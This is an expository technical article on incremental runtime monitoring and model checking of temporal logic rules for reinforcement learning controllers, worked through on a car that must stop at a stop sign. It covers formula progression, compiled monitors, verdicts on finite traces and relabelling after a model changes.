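# Incremental checking of temporal logic properties for reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical control

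## Learning agents, temporal logic and two kinds of incremental check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a car, a robot arm or a drone. Temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli, is a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "stop before you enter the intersection". Researchers have combined the two for more than a decade. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) traces the main line of this work to a 2014 paper.

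A learned controller is usually a neural network, which an engineer cannot read like an ordinary program, and a reward that looks sensible can still produce dangerous driving. A written rule gives the engineer something exact to test the behaviour against. But the agent acts many times a second and changes as it learns, so the verifier (the program that tests behaviour against the rule) may have to run at every step or after every change. Incremental checking makes this practical because the verifier keeps its earlier results and processes only what is new.

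### A car at a stop sign

*WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) presents a driving simulator built around a car that must stop at a stop sign before it crosses an intersection. The agent is the learning program that drives the car. At each time step, it receives the state, a description of the situation at that moment, and chooses an action. In this simulator, the state includes the car's position, speed, heading and steering angle, and an action sets the car's acceleration and how fast the steering wheel turns. The car then moves, and the agent receives a new state and a reward, a number that is high for desirable outcomes and low for bad ones such as a collision.

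An episode is one run from start to finish. Some tasks have a natural end (a robot reaches its goal or falls over) and others, such as controlling traffic lights, have none (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The car's episode can end when the car reaches the far side, hits something, breaks a traffic rule or runs out of time.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can name one action for each state or give a probability to each possible action, and learning consists of changing the policy so that it collects more reward. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by five elements: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries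 to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value.

The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This holds well enough for the motion of a car, but not for whether the driver obeyed the stop sign. A car rolling at walking pace towards the edge of the intersection may have stopped a second ago, or it may be about to run the sign. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so a state made up only of positions and speeds can't distinguish them. Many of the methods below supply this missing history.

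### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false in a single state, such as `in_stop_region`. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of atomic propositions true in it. One run of the system produces a trace, t₀ t₁ t₂ …, where tᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. In the standard theory, traces are infinite.

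If p is an atomic proposition and φ and ψ are formulas, the grammar of LTL is

φ ::= true | p | not φ | φ and ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

and the temporal operators have the following meanings.

| Formula | Read as | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| `X φ` | next φ | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| `φ U ψ` | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to j − 1 |
| `F φ` | eventually φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ i |
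| `G φ` | always φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ i |

F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates "not F not φ". The arrow in φ => ψ is ordinary implication, which is false only where φ is true and ψ is false. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

The stop-sign rule, which Lee and colleagues use with a slightly longer name for the second proposition, is

`G(in_stop_region => (in_stop_region U has_stopped))`

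In words, the rule is that at every step, if the car is in the stop region, it stays there until it has stopped. A car that enters the region, stops and drives on satisfies the rule. A car that rolls through violates it at the first step at which it is outside the region and still has not stopped. The until operator is also "strong", meaning that its second condition must eventually come true, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out for their own version of LTL in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. A car that creeps forward forever inside the stop region, ever more slowly but without stopping, therefore also violates the rule.

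The rule also depends on `has_stopped` staying true after the halt, while the car pulls away within the region. If the proposition meant "is stationary now", each later step at which the car was moving in the region would require a new halt, and a car that accelerates gradually could never leave without breaking the rule. Lee and colleagues use a flag in the car's state to record that it has stopped, which is the simplest way to give a state memory.

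### Safety and liveness

A safety property is one whose every violation can be proved from a finite trace. `G(in_intersection => intersection_is_clear)`, from the same simulator, is a safety property because if the car ever enters an occupied intersection, the trace up to that moment proves the violation. A liveness property is one that no finite trace can violate. `F at_goal`, "the car eventually reaches the far side", is a liveness property because the car might still arrive, however long it has already taken.

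Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of Alpern and Schneider's classic theorem that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Applied to the stop-sign rule, the theorem separates the two ways of breaking it. The safety part is "do not leave the stop region before you have stopped", which a car visibly violates by rolling through. The liveness part is "whenever you are in the stop region, you eventually have stopped". The car that creeps for ever violates only this part, and there is no identifiable moment at which it does so.

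In practice, a time limit removes much of the trouble. "The car reaches the far side within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, since a trace of that length without an arrival refutes it. Researchers do not always use "safety" and "liveness" strictly. Lee and colleagues use `G(not stopped_now)` to keep a learning car moving and list it among their "liveness conditions". By the definition above it is a safety property, because one stationary step permanently refutes it.

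### From a formula to an automaton and a product

To check a formula, a program first translates it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The automaton reads a trace one step at a time, and the propositions true at that step determine the next state. The translation uses the fact that φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds now exactly when either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. A condition on the whole future thus becomes a test of the present step and a condition to check from the next step on. Könighofer's *Model Checking for LTL*, taught at Graz University of Technology, presents the textbook method, in which each state is a set of subformulas that must hold from that point on. The number of such sets grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

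For the stop-sign rule, three internal states are enough. The automaton starts in q₀.

| Internal state | Outside the region, has not stopped | In the region, has not stopped | Has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: no stop pending | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ |
| q₁: stop pending | q₂ | q₁ | q₀ |
| q₂: rule broken | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

The first column of outcomes shows what the automaton's state records. "Outside the region, has not stopped" is harmless for a car on the approach road but a violation for a car that was in the stop region one step earlier.

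Because LTL is about infinite traces, the automaton also needs a criterion for accepting an infinite run. In a Büchi automaton, the most common type, some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here q₀ is the accepting state. The car that creeps for ever keeps the automaton in q₁, so the automaton correctly rejects the trace.

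Some formulas need a Büchi automaton that sometimes has a choice of next state. Manganaris and colleagues explain that this is awkward for a learning agent because the right choice can depend on events arbitrarily far in the future. A common remedy is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which restricts the choices enough that the history alone can settle them. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses this type partly because its acceptance condition is simpler and partly because the main alternative, the deterministic Rabin automaton, can be doubly exponential in size.

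The automaton and the MDP then run in parallel as one system, called the product. Each product state is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the car and q is a state of the automaton. If the agent takes action a in (s, q), the product moves to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′, where q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q by reading the label of s′. (A limit-deterministic automaton adds some jumps in which the car does not move.) If two cars beyond the intersection have the same position and speed but only one of them stopped, the product pairs that car with q₀ and the other with q₂. A reward or policy that depends only on the current product state can therefore differ between them. Manganaris and colleagues describe this as the minimal memory needed to use a rule about history in an MDP.

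The construction is still standard, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) uses it with little modification. But the product can be large, with up to as many states as the number of MDP states times the number of automaton states. Ten rules with three internal states each give up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for every state of the car. *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) therefore computes automaton moves as the agent reaches them during learning, instead of building the whole product in advance. Hau and Abate do the same.

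### Checking a model and checking a trace

Model checking decides whether all behaviours of a model satisfy a property. In the procedure Könighofer describes for LTL, the model checker negates the formula and builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate the original formula. It then intersects this automaton with the model, which it also treats as an automaton. If no trace belongs to both, the model satisfies the property. Otherwise, the model checker returns a shared trace as a counterexample, which consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. In a counterexample for the stop sign, the car could roll through and then loop along the open road, or it could loop inside the stop region without halting. The model checker finds the endless loop in the stop region as easily as the roll-through because it works on the finite graph behind the infinite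 traces.

For an MDP under a fixed policy, probabilistic model checking computes the probability that the property holds, for example that the car obeys the stop sign in 99.8% of runs. Either way, the procedure needs a model, and according to Könighofer's lecture, most of the time there is none. Someone has to write it, or a program has to learn it from data.

A monitor needs no model of the car. It reads one trace as the trace unfolds and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or undecided. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the usual definition, under which a monitor may return "satisfied" only if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, and "violated" only if every continuation violates it, so neither verdict can change later.

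Under these strict conditions, a monitor can report a violation of the stop-sign rule as soon as a car rolls through, but it can never report that a car has satisfied the rule. The rule begins with "always" and the next stop sign may lie ahead, so the verdict is still "undecided" after a flawless crossing. The monitor can never report the endless creep either. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite trace can settle whether a property of the form "every request eventually gets an answer" holds, and the liveness part of the stop-sign rule has this form. A system that learns from verdicts therefore needs a convention for undecided cases, such as setting a time limit or treating the end of an episode as the end of the trace.

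Monitoring and model checking also differ in which behaviours they cover. A monitor checks only the crossings it observes, so a thousand lawful crossings do not establish that the next one will be lawful. A model checker covers every crossing that the model allows, but it needs much more computation, and its result applies to the real road only as far as the model is accurate.

### Two meanings of "incremental"

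The literature calls two rather different procedures incremental, and their savings have different sources.

In a stepwise check, the rule stays fixed while the trace grows. The verifier keeps a summary of the past and updates it with each new state. With the automaton above, the summary is always one of three values, however long the car has driven. Lee and colleagues use "incremental" in this sense when they call their verifier an incremental monitor.

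In a recheck, the model or the policy changes, and the verifier reuses results from before the change. This sense of "incremental" comes from software engineering. *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2018) describes incremental verification as reusing as much of an earlier result as possible when a program changes. Its method attaches partial results to the nodes of a tree that represents the program. After an edit, it recomputes the part of the tree that changed. If the result at the top of that part differs from the earlier one, the method then recomputes only the results on the path from there to the root. Otherwise, it stops.

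Bianculli and colleagues start from the observation that changes to software are often local, but changes to a learning agent may not be. They are local when Hau and Abate's agent learns a model with a finite number of states, because it counts the transitions it has seen and one new observation changes the estimates for only one state and action. But a training step on a neural network usually adjusts many weights at once, and the policy may then behave slightly differently in every state, which could leave a verifier with very few old results to reuse.

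"Incremental" has a third meaning in bounded model checking, which searches for violations up to a set number of steps. There it means raising that limit while keeping the work from the earlier search. Unlike a stepwise check or a recheck, a full check starts from scratch.

### Why learning multiplies the checks

An engineer may need to verify a finished controller only once, or once per release, but verification during learning runs far more often. Lee and colleagues report that their verifier runs "in the innermost loops" of training and also inside the planner. They trained a separate policy for each of five manoeuvres, for a million steps each, so the verifier checks any rule that applies throughout five million times before any planning takes place.

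Planning adds more checks. Many agents simulate possible futures before they act and choose the action whose futures turn out best. Every simulated step is part of a trace, so the rule applies to it too. Hau and Abate's planner advances the automaton state at each simulated step. It abandons a simulated future and gives it a value of zero as soon as the automaton reaches a state from which it can no longer accept, which is q₂ for the stop-sign rule. As an illustration, a planner that simulates 100 futures of 20 steps for each decision performs up to 2,000 checks per decision.

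A verifier that reread the whole trace at every step would read one state at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 over an episode of n steps. For 1,000 steps, that is 500,500 readings, compared with 1,000 for a stepwise check. Similarly, if a full check of a model took one second and had to be repeated after each of a million policy changes during training, the rechecks alone would take more than eleven days. Without some form of reuse, designers check less often or settle for a smaller model.

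### What proof, timing, simulation and field observation can answer

Claims about these methods rest on four kinds of evidence, and it is easy to take one for another.

A mathematical proof can establish that a verifier's verdicts are correct, or that every behaviour of a model satisfies a rule. It covers infinitely many cases, but it holds only under its assumptions. According to Könighofer, shields, which are components that remove or replace unsafe actions, depend on a correct model that contains everything that matters for safety, and on the agent's observations being correct. For example, a proof about the stop-sign rule does not guarantee that a car will stop if its camera misses the sign.

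Timing measurements show how long a check takes, and so whether it fits between two control steps or makes training impractically slow. They don't show whether the verdict was correct, and they hold for the computer, formulas and traces used in the experiment. An average can also hide an occasional slow step, which matters more than the average when the agent is controlling a moving car.

Simulated trials can measure how often an agent that learns with the check in place breaks the rule, how often it completes its task, and how much training it needs. But they cover only a sample of its possible behaviours. If a car ran the stop sign in 3% of crossings, a test of 100 independent crossings would still show no violations about one time in twenty. Manganaris and colleagues make the same point about falsification, the deliberate search for a violation, which is good at finding faults but cannot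 guarantee that there are none.

Observation of physical systems is the only evidence that includes the real sensors, brakes and other drivers, as well as the step from a camera image to a proposition like `in_stop_region`, but it is also the scarcest. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, describe a general trade-off between realism and coverage. Model checking covers its whole model but leaves out much physical detail. Simulation includes more detail but covers less. Experiments with a real robot are the most realistic, but cost, time and safety make them the fewest. The researchers applied all three methods to a task in which a robot hands an object to a person. The results at first disagreed, and the researchers had to revise their models and their statements of the requirements before the three methods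 agreed.

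## What is proved about checking a trace step by step

A stepwise check returns the right verdicts only if its summary of the trace keeps everything about the past that can still affect them. Two kinds of summary do this, a formula that the verifier rewrites after each state in the trace and the current state of an automaton built before the first step.

### Three verdicts on a finite trace

A monitor returns "satisfied" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the property, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give LTL this three-valued meaning on finite traces and argue that two values would mislead. For example, a rule might say that a certain error must not occur before a program has called its initialisation function. Once the program has made the call without the error,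 the rule holds for good. Before the call, the error could still break it. A two-valued monitor that reports "true" in both situations doesn't show whether the rule can still be broken.

Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019), in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, give a small example in which all three verdicts occur. A leader drone should fly to a destination and wait there until two followers have arrived. With a, b and c for "the leader is there", "the first follower is there" and "the second follower is there", their formula is

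`(not a) U (a U (b and c))`

If the leader arrives, then the first follower, then the second, the verdict is "undecided" until the last arrival and "satisfied" from then on. If the leader leaves before the second follower arrives, the verdict is "violated". The formula is a little weaker than the sentence it translates, because it also holds if both followers arrive and the leader never does. Proofs about monitors take the formula as given, so they can't reveal this kind of translation error.

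A verifier cannot check a formula by storing only a verdict for each part and combining them, because the same verdicts for the parts can give different verdicts for the whole. Before the first state, both halves of `F a or F not a` ("eventually a, or eventually not a") are undecided, but the whole formula is already satisfied, since the first state must make one half true. Both halves of `F b or F not c` are also undecided, and so is the whole formula.

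### Rewriting the formula after each state

Formula progression stores what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The technique comes from automated planning, and *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives its rules for all LTL operators. Let σ be the set of atomic propositions true in the newest state, and let P(φ, σ) be the formula that replaces φ once the verifier has read that state.

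| Formula | Replacement P after reading σ |
|---|---|
| `true`, `false` | no change |
| atomic proposition `p` | `true` if p is in σ, otherwise `false` |
| `not φ` | not P(φ, σ) |
| `φ and ψ` | P(φ, σ) and P(ψ, σ) |
| `φ or ψ` | P(φ, σ) or P(ψ, σ) |
| `X φ` | φ |
| `φ U ψ` | P(ψ, σ) or (P(φ, σ) and φ U ψ) |
| `F φ` | P(φ, σ) or F φ |
| `G φ` | P(φ, σ) and G φ |

Bauer and Falcone prove that a trace σw, consisting of a state σ followed by an infinite trace w, satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies P(φ, σ). The verifier can therefore discard σ after rewriting φ as P(φ, σ), and by repeating this at each step it can discard the whole past.

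The stop-sign rule R is `G(in_stop_region => S)`, where S is `in_stop_region U has_stopped`. Suppose a car approaches the sign, rolls through the stop region for two steps and leaves without stopping.

| State | Effect of the rules | Stored formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside the region | The implication becomes `true` | `R` | undecided |
| 2. Inside, moving | The implication becomes `S` | `S and R` | undecided |
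| 3. Inside, moving | `S` stays `S`, and `R` again yields `S and R` | `S and R` | undecided |
| 4. Outside, has not stopped | `S` becomes `false` | `false` | violated |

The second row shows how the rules apply. The implication `in_stop_region => S` means "not in_stop_region or S". In state 2, `in_stop_region` is true and `has_stopped` is false, so by the rule for until, S becomes "false or (true and S)", which simplifies to S. The implication becomes "not true or S", which is also S. In state 4, both propositions are false, so S becomes "false or (false and S)", which is false, and no later state can change that. If the car had stopped in state 3 instead, S would have become true and only R would have remained.

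In state 3 the rules produce `S and S and R`, and the verifier has to drop the duplicate `S`. Otherwise, a car that crept through the region for 200 steps would leave 200 copies of `S` in memory.

The three stored formulas R, `S and R` and `false` correspond exactly to the automaton states q₀, q₁ and q₂ from the previous section. Progression computes these states one at a time, as the trace reaches them.

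### Compiling the monitor in advance

The alternative is to compute all the states and moves before the first step. Leucker (2025) goes through the standard construction in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*.

1. The program builds two Büchi automata, one that accepts the traces that satisfy φ and one that accepts the traces that violate it.
2. For every state of both automata, it tests whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there.
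3. It makes each automaton deterministic. The new states are sets of old ones, since a Büchi automaton may have several possible runs on the same trace.
4. It runs the two results side by side and attaches a verdict to each combined state. If the automaton for φ can no longer accept anything, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the violations can no longer accept anything, the verdict is "satisfied". In all other states it is "undecided".
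5. It merges states that no continuation can tell apart.

For the stop-sign rule this leaves three states, and the verdict is undecided in q₀ and q₁ and violated in the third. The Büchi automaton could reject the car that creeps for ever because only one of q₀ and q₁ was accepting. In the monitor, these two states differ only in what happens if the car leaves the region. The monitor is identical to the one for the safety part of the rule alone, so the requirement that the car eventually stop does not affect any verdict.

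According to Leucker, the Büchi automata in this construction can be exponentially large in the length of the formula, and the monitor can be doubly exponentially large because step 3 forms sets of states. As a rough illustration, an automaton with 2⁵ = 32 states has 2³², or more than four billion, sets of states. The last step minimizes the monitor, so no smaller deterministic monitor gives the same verdicts.

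Such sizes seem to be rare in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for the LTL formulas in a well-known collection of real-world specifications by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues. Almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The collection predates learned controllers, though, and a designer who joins many traffic rules into one formula could get a much larger monitor.

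### What each step costs

| | Progression | Monitor automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the first step | none | up to doubly exponential in the formula's length |
| Work at each step | rewrite and simplify the stored formula | look up one transition |
| Memory during a run | the stored formula | the transition table and the current state |
| Worst case | the stored formula becomes exponentially long | the automaton has doubly exponentially many states |

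The two worst cases, an exponentially long formula and a doubly exponential automaton, are two ways of storing the same amount of information. Progression only produces combinations, by "and", "or" and "not", of parts of the original formula. If there are n such parts, the combinations have at most 2^(2ⁿ) different truth tables, so recording the current one takes up to 2ⁿ bits. With a good enough simplifier, a verifier's memory use therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the trace. With a weak simplifier, memory use may grow as the trace gets longer. Bauer and Falcone name this growth as the disadvantage of progression, but report that some practical simplification rules usually prevent it.

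For a learning agent with a fixed rule, the compiled monitor is usually the better choice if it fits in memory. Bauer and colleagues note that a program typically generates a monitor only once, so running it efficiently matters more than building it efficiently. Training uses the same small table for millions of steps. Progression makes more sense when the formula is long and any one run visits only a few of its states, or when the rules change from task to task.

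Both methods read each state once, which gives the saving described in the previous section: an episode of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 readings, compared with 500,500 for a full check after every step. For an episode of n steps, the full checks take (n + 1)/2 times as many readings, so longer episodes save more. A single full check at the end of the 1,000-step episode would also take only 1,000 readings, but the agent would not learn that it had run the stop sign until the episode was over. These figures count only readings, and a reading takes more computation in progression than in a table look-up. The saving applies only to a growing trace, since a changed model calls for a recheck.

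### Simplification and late verdicts

A monitor is sound if it never returns a wrong verdict, and complete if it never returns "undecided" when the trace so far already determines the verdict. Progression is sound even without simplification, but its completeness depends on how well the verifier simplifies formulas.

Bauer and Falcone state that the verdict is "undecided" whenever progression has produced neither `true` nor `false`. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, point out that this requires the verifier to simplify formulas, a condition Bauer and Falcone do not mention. For example, if `a` is true in the first state, `F a` can become `true or (true and F a)`, depending on how one writes out the definition of `F`. Unless the verifier simplifies this to `true`, it returns "undecided" when the verdict should be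 "satisfied".

Ordinary propositional simplification is enough there, but not for `X a or X not a`. This formula is satisfied before the trace begins, because the next state must either contain `a` or not. A simplifier that treats `X a` and `X not a` as unrelated statements detects this only after reading a state, one step late.

The delay can also be unlimited. Suppose a designer gives a car two rules, `G in_lane` and `F (at_goal and not in_lane)`, because the goal lies outside the lane. No trace satisfies both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But as long as the car stays in its lane, progression leaves both rules unchanged. A verifier with only propositional simplification then keeps reporting "undecided", and an agent could train for days on a task it cannot complete.

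Completeness therefore requires a simplifier that turns every tautology (a formula true on all traces) into `true` and every contradiction into `false`. Amjad and colleagues describe a simple but slow way to do this by converting the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and testing whether each accepts any trace. The compiled monitor does essentially the same test in step 2, once per automaton state before the run, while a complete progression monitor would have to do it on new stored formulas during the run. Many implementations use the weaker simplifier, even though some verdicts then come late.

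### Machine-checked proofs

The 2024 paper by Amjad and colleagues also contains the previously missing proof, written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). Two lemmas about a single step show that a trace beginning with σ settles φ as true exactly when the rest of the trace settles P(φ, σ) as true, and likewise for false. The main theorem follows by induction on the length of the trace. It states that a finite trace u satisfies φ, in the three-valued sense, if and only if the formula left after progression through u is true on every trace, and violates φ if and only if that formula is false on every trace.

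The theorem concerns the meaning of the final formula, not whether it literally reads `true`, so the proof does not depend on a particular simplifier. However, the theorem verifies the method rather than any implementation of it, and an implementation with a weak simplifier is sound but incomplete.

*Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) comes closer to working software, because its verified algorithm is executable and Isabelle can export it as code in four programming languages. The paper covers mission-time LTL, in which each temporal operator carries a finite time interval, such as "within the next 50 steps". The formalisation is about 3,300 lines long and fixes errors in the original correctness proofs. Those errors don't necessarily mean that the algorithm was wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on pen-and-paper proofs for a safety-critical monitor.

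In the most recent work, *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad and colleagues extend their 2024 results by classifying the rules that a monitor can usefully check. The Isabelle proofs now exceed 2,900 lines. For compiled monitors, Leucker restates the corresponding theorem that, after any finite trace, the monitor's output equals the three-valued verdict.

None of these results covers the earlier step from sensor readings to propositions.

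### Branching futures in a planner

A planner that simulates possible futures builds a tree. The root is the current state, each branch is an action with one of its outcomes, and every other node is a simulated state. Each path from the root continues the real trace in a different way, so each path needs its own verdict.

The planner can handle this by storing the monitor's state in each node alongside the car's state. To create a child node, it copies the parent's monitor state and updates the copy using the child's propositions. With progression, the stored state is a formula. Bauer and Falcone mention this use of progression, where a planner rewrites a temporal goal as it searches. With a compiled monitor, the stored state is a number, and two bits are enough for the stop-sign rule.

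Each branch needs its own copy of the monitor so that branches don't affect each other. If the planner used a single monitor for the whole tree and first simulated a future in which the car rolls through the sign, the monitor would enter q₂ and never leave it. The planner would then reject every other future, including those in which the car stops. The root also has to start from the monitor state of the real trace. A car that is already in the stop region when planning begins must still stop, but a monitor reset to q₀ would allow it to leave without stopping.

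This procedure is correct by the theorems above, because the path to a node is a finite trace. If a planner merges nodes to save memory, it can combine two with the same position and speed only if their monitor states also match.

For example, a planner that looks ten steps ahead and considers three actions at each step, each with a single outcome, builds a tree with 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 nodes below the root. With copied monitor states, the verifier reads one new state per node. If it reread the path from the root for every node, it would need 841,449 readings. Rereading 500 steps of real driving each time as well would bring the total for a single decision to about 45 million.

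### Rules that never receive a verdict

No stepwise check can return a verdict that the finite trace does not determine. The standard example is `G F p`, "p holds infinitely often", which might express that a patrol robot keeps returning to its base. After any finite trace, the robot could keep returning forever or never return again, so the verdict is always "undecided". Step 5 of the compilation then merges all states of the monitor into one, so a designer who compiles such a rule can see before training that the monitor is useless.

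Researchers disagree about which rules deserve the name "monitorable". Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions and prove how they relate. The three most useful here are:

- Under the weak definition, at least one finite trace settles the rule.
- Under the definition by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, every finite trace has some continuation that settles the rule.
- Under the strong definition, every infinite trace settles the rule after finitely many steps.

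The stop-sign rule meets the first two definitions. A car can always break the rule at a later sign, so a verdict remains possible. The rule fails the third definition because a car that obeys every sign never receives a verdict. A rule with a fixed deadline, such as arrival within 1,000 steps, meets all three.

All safety properties meet the second definition. So do all guarantee properties, such as `F at_goal`, for which every satisfying trace has a finite beginning that already proves satisfaction. Any finite combination of safety and guarantee properties by "and", "or" and "not" also meets it. A rule that meets only the weak definition can become impossible to settle partway through a trace. For example, `G F p or X q` receives the verdict "satisfied" if q holds in the second state, but if q does not hold there, no later state can settle the rule. Bauer and colleagues call such a beginning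 "ugly". Combining two weakly monitorable rules can also produce a rule that is not monitorable at all. `G F p or X q` and `G F p or X not q` are both weakly monitorable, but joining them with "and" gives `G F p`, which is not. It is therefore safer to test the combined rule than each part.

### Episodes that end undecided

A learning system often needs a definite result when an episode ends. If the three-valued verdict is still "undecided" at that point, the designer must choose a convention for resolving it.

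The simplest way to handle an "undecided" verdict is to fix a default for each type of rule. For a safety property, "undecided" means no violation has occurred yet, and the designer can count it as satisfied. For a guarantee property such as `F at_goal`, it means the agent has not reached the goal yet, and the designer can count it as violated. Amjad and colleagues confirm that these two types need nothing more. But the stop-sign rule belongs to neither type, because its strong until adds a liveness part, and no single default suits it.

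LTL on finite traces (LTLf) instead treats the episode as a complete trace. `G φ` means that φ holds at every step up to the last, `F φ` means that φ holds at at least one step, and `X φ` is false at the last step because there is no next one. A progression monitor can apply this convention without rereading the trace. For a formula without X, the monitor replaces each always-formula left in the stored formula at the end of the episode with `true`, and each remaining eventually- or until-formula with `false`. For the stop-sign rule, R becomes `true`, and `S and R` becomes `false`.

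A third convention, RV-LTL, has four values. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, keep the two definite verdicts and split "undecided" into "possibly satisfied" and "possibly violated". RV-LTL takes its provisional verdicts from LTL on finite traces. *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* justifies the design by setting out four requirements for such logics and showing that no earlier logic readily met them.

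| Episode | Three-valued | LTLf | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops, then crosses | undecided | satisfied | possibly satisfied |
| Time runs out with the car in the region, not yet stopped | undecided | violated | possibly violated |
| The car rolls through | violated | violated | violated |

LTLf gives the expected answers in the first and last rows, and it also catches the car that creeps until time runs out. But the middle row includes a car that entered the region one step before the time limit and was braking normally. LTLf counts its episode as a violation because of when the episode ended.

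Amjad and colleagues object to RV-LTL on similar grounds. They argue that LTLf is a logic of completed traces, and an interrupted observation is not one. Their example is a light that flashes on and off, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The provisional verdict is "satisfied" if the observation stops while the light is on and "violated" if it stops one step later, because on a finite trace `G F p` means only that p holds at the last step. If a designer used this verdict as a reward for the patrol robot, the robot could stay away from its base until just before the episode ended and still collect the reward.

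Whether the objection applies depends on why the episode ended. If the car reached the far side and finished the task, the trace is complete and LTLf describes it correctly. If a time limit cut the episode short, the trace is only the beginning of a longer one, and "undecided" is the more accurate verdict. A designer can avoid the question by writing the deadline into the rule, as mission-time LTL requires for every temporal operator. Each rule then gets a definite verdict once the trace is long enough, but `G` means "for the next n steps" instead of "always".

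## What is proved about rechecking a changed model

A model may need rechecking because a road has closed or because the agent has learned that its brakes work less well in the rain. Rechecking is correct if it always returns the same verdict as a full check of the new model. The verifier must therefore reliably identify which earlier results the change can affect.

*Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues, 2014) proves a result about rechecking a changed model against an LTL property, developed for computer networks. To reroute traffic, an operator changes the switches one at a time, and every intermediate configuration must obey rules such as "each packet eventually reaches its destination". A program that searches for a safe order of changes has to check many models, most of which differ from an earlier one at a single switch. A learning agent that revises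 its model state by state creates a similar workload.

### What a label records

The model is a finite graph without probabilities. Each state has a set of true atomic propositions and at least one outgoing transition. Many paths can start at the same state, so a formula may hold on some of them and fail on others.

The algorithm lists every subformula of the rule φ and its negation. A maximally consistent set contains exactly one formula from each pair and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can contain both `F a` and `not F b`, but if it contains `F a or F b`, it must also contain at least one of `F a` and `F b`. Each set describes everything about a path that matters to φ. A state's label is the collection of all sets that describe some path from that state.

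A collection of sets records which formulas hold on the same path from a state, so the verifier can check whether a single path reaches both a and b by looking for one set that contains both `F a` and `F b`. A plain list of formulas would lose this information, because it would contain both formulas even if one path reached a and only a different path reached b.

The label of a state follows from the labels of its successors. A final state, whose only transition leads back to itself, has a single path, which repeats that state forever. On this path `X β`, `F β`, `G β` and `α U β` all hold exactly when β holds. For any other state q, a set M belongs to the label if M agrees with the propositions true in q and some successor's label contains a set M′ that meets these conditions:

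- `X β` is in M exactly when β is in M′.
- `α U β` is in M exactly when β is in M, or α is in M and `α U β` is in M′.

The verifier uses the same one-step expansion of "until" as progression, but works from the end of each path back to its start. The model satisfies φ if every set in the label of every initial state contains φ.

McClurg and colleagues also allow the operator "release". The formula `α R β` requires β to hold up to and including the first step at which α holds, or forever if α never holds. Their printed rule is wrong under this standard meaning because it accepts any path on which α holds now, even if β does not. The rule is still correct for `G β`, which abbreviates `false R β`. The error may be only a slip in the paper, but an implementation should use the standard rule.

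### Relabelling after a change

Suppose a change affects the outgoing transitions of a set of states U, while the states, their propositions and the initial states stay the same. A state that cannot reach U has the same paths as before, so its label is still correct. Only the states in U and those that can reach U, together called the ancestors of U, may need new labels. The verifier relabels U, then the predecessors of U, then their predecessors, and so on. McClurg and colleagues prove by induction on the distance from U that every label is correct at the end, and therefore that the verdict matches that of a full check.

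They illustrate this with seven states, H to N, where H is the initial state. H leads to I and J, I leads to K and L, and J leads to M. K, L, M and N are final states; a is true in K and M, and b is true in L and N. The change replaces J's transition to M with a transition to N. To keep the example short, the table lists the formulas that hold on at least one path instead of the full sets.

| State | Before the change | After the change |
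|---|---|---|
| H | `F a`, `F b` | recomputed: `F a`, `F b` |
| I | `F a`, `F b` | kept |
| J | `F a` | recomputed: `F b` |
| K, M | `F a` | kept |
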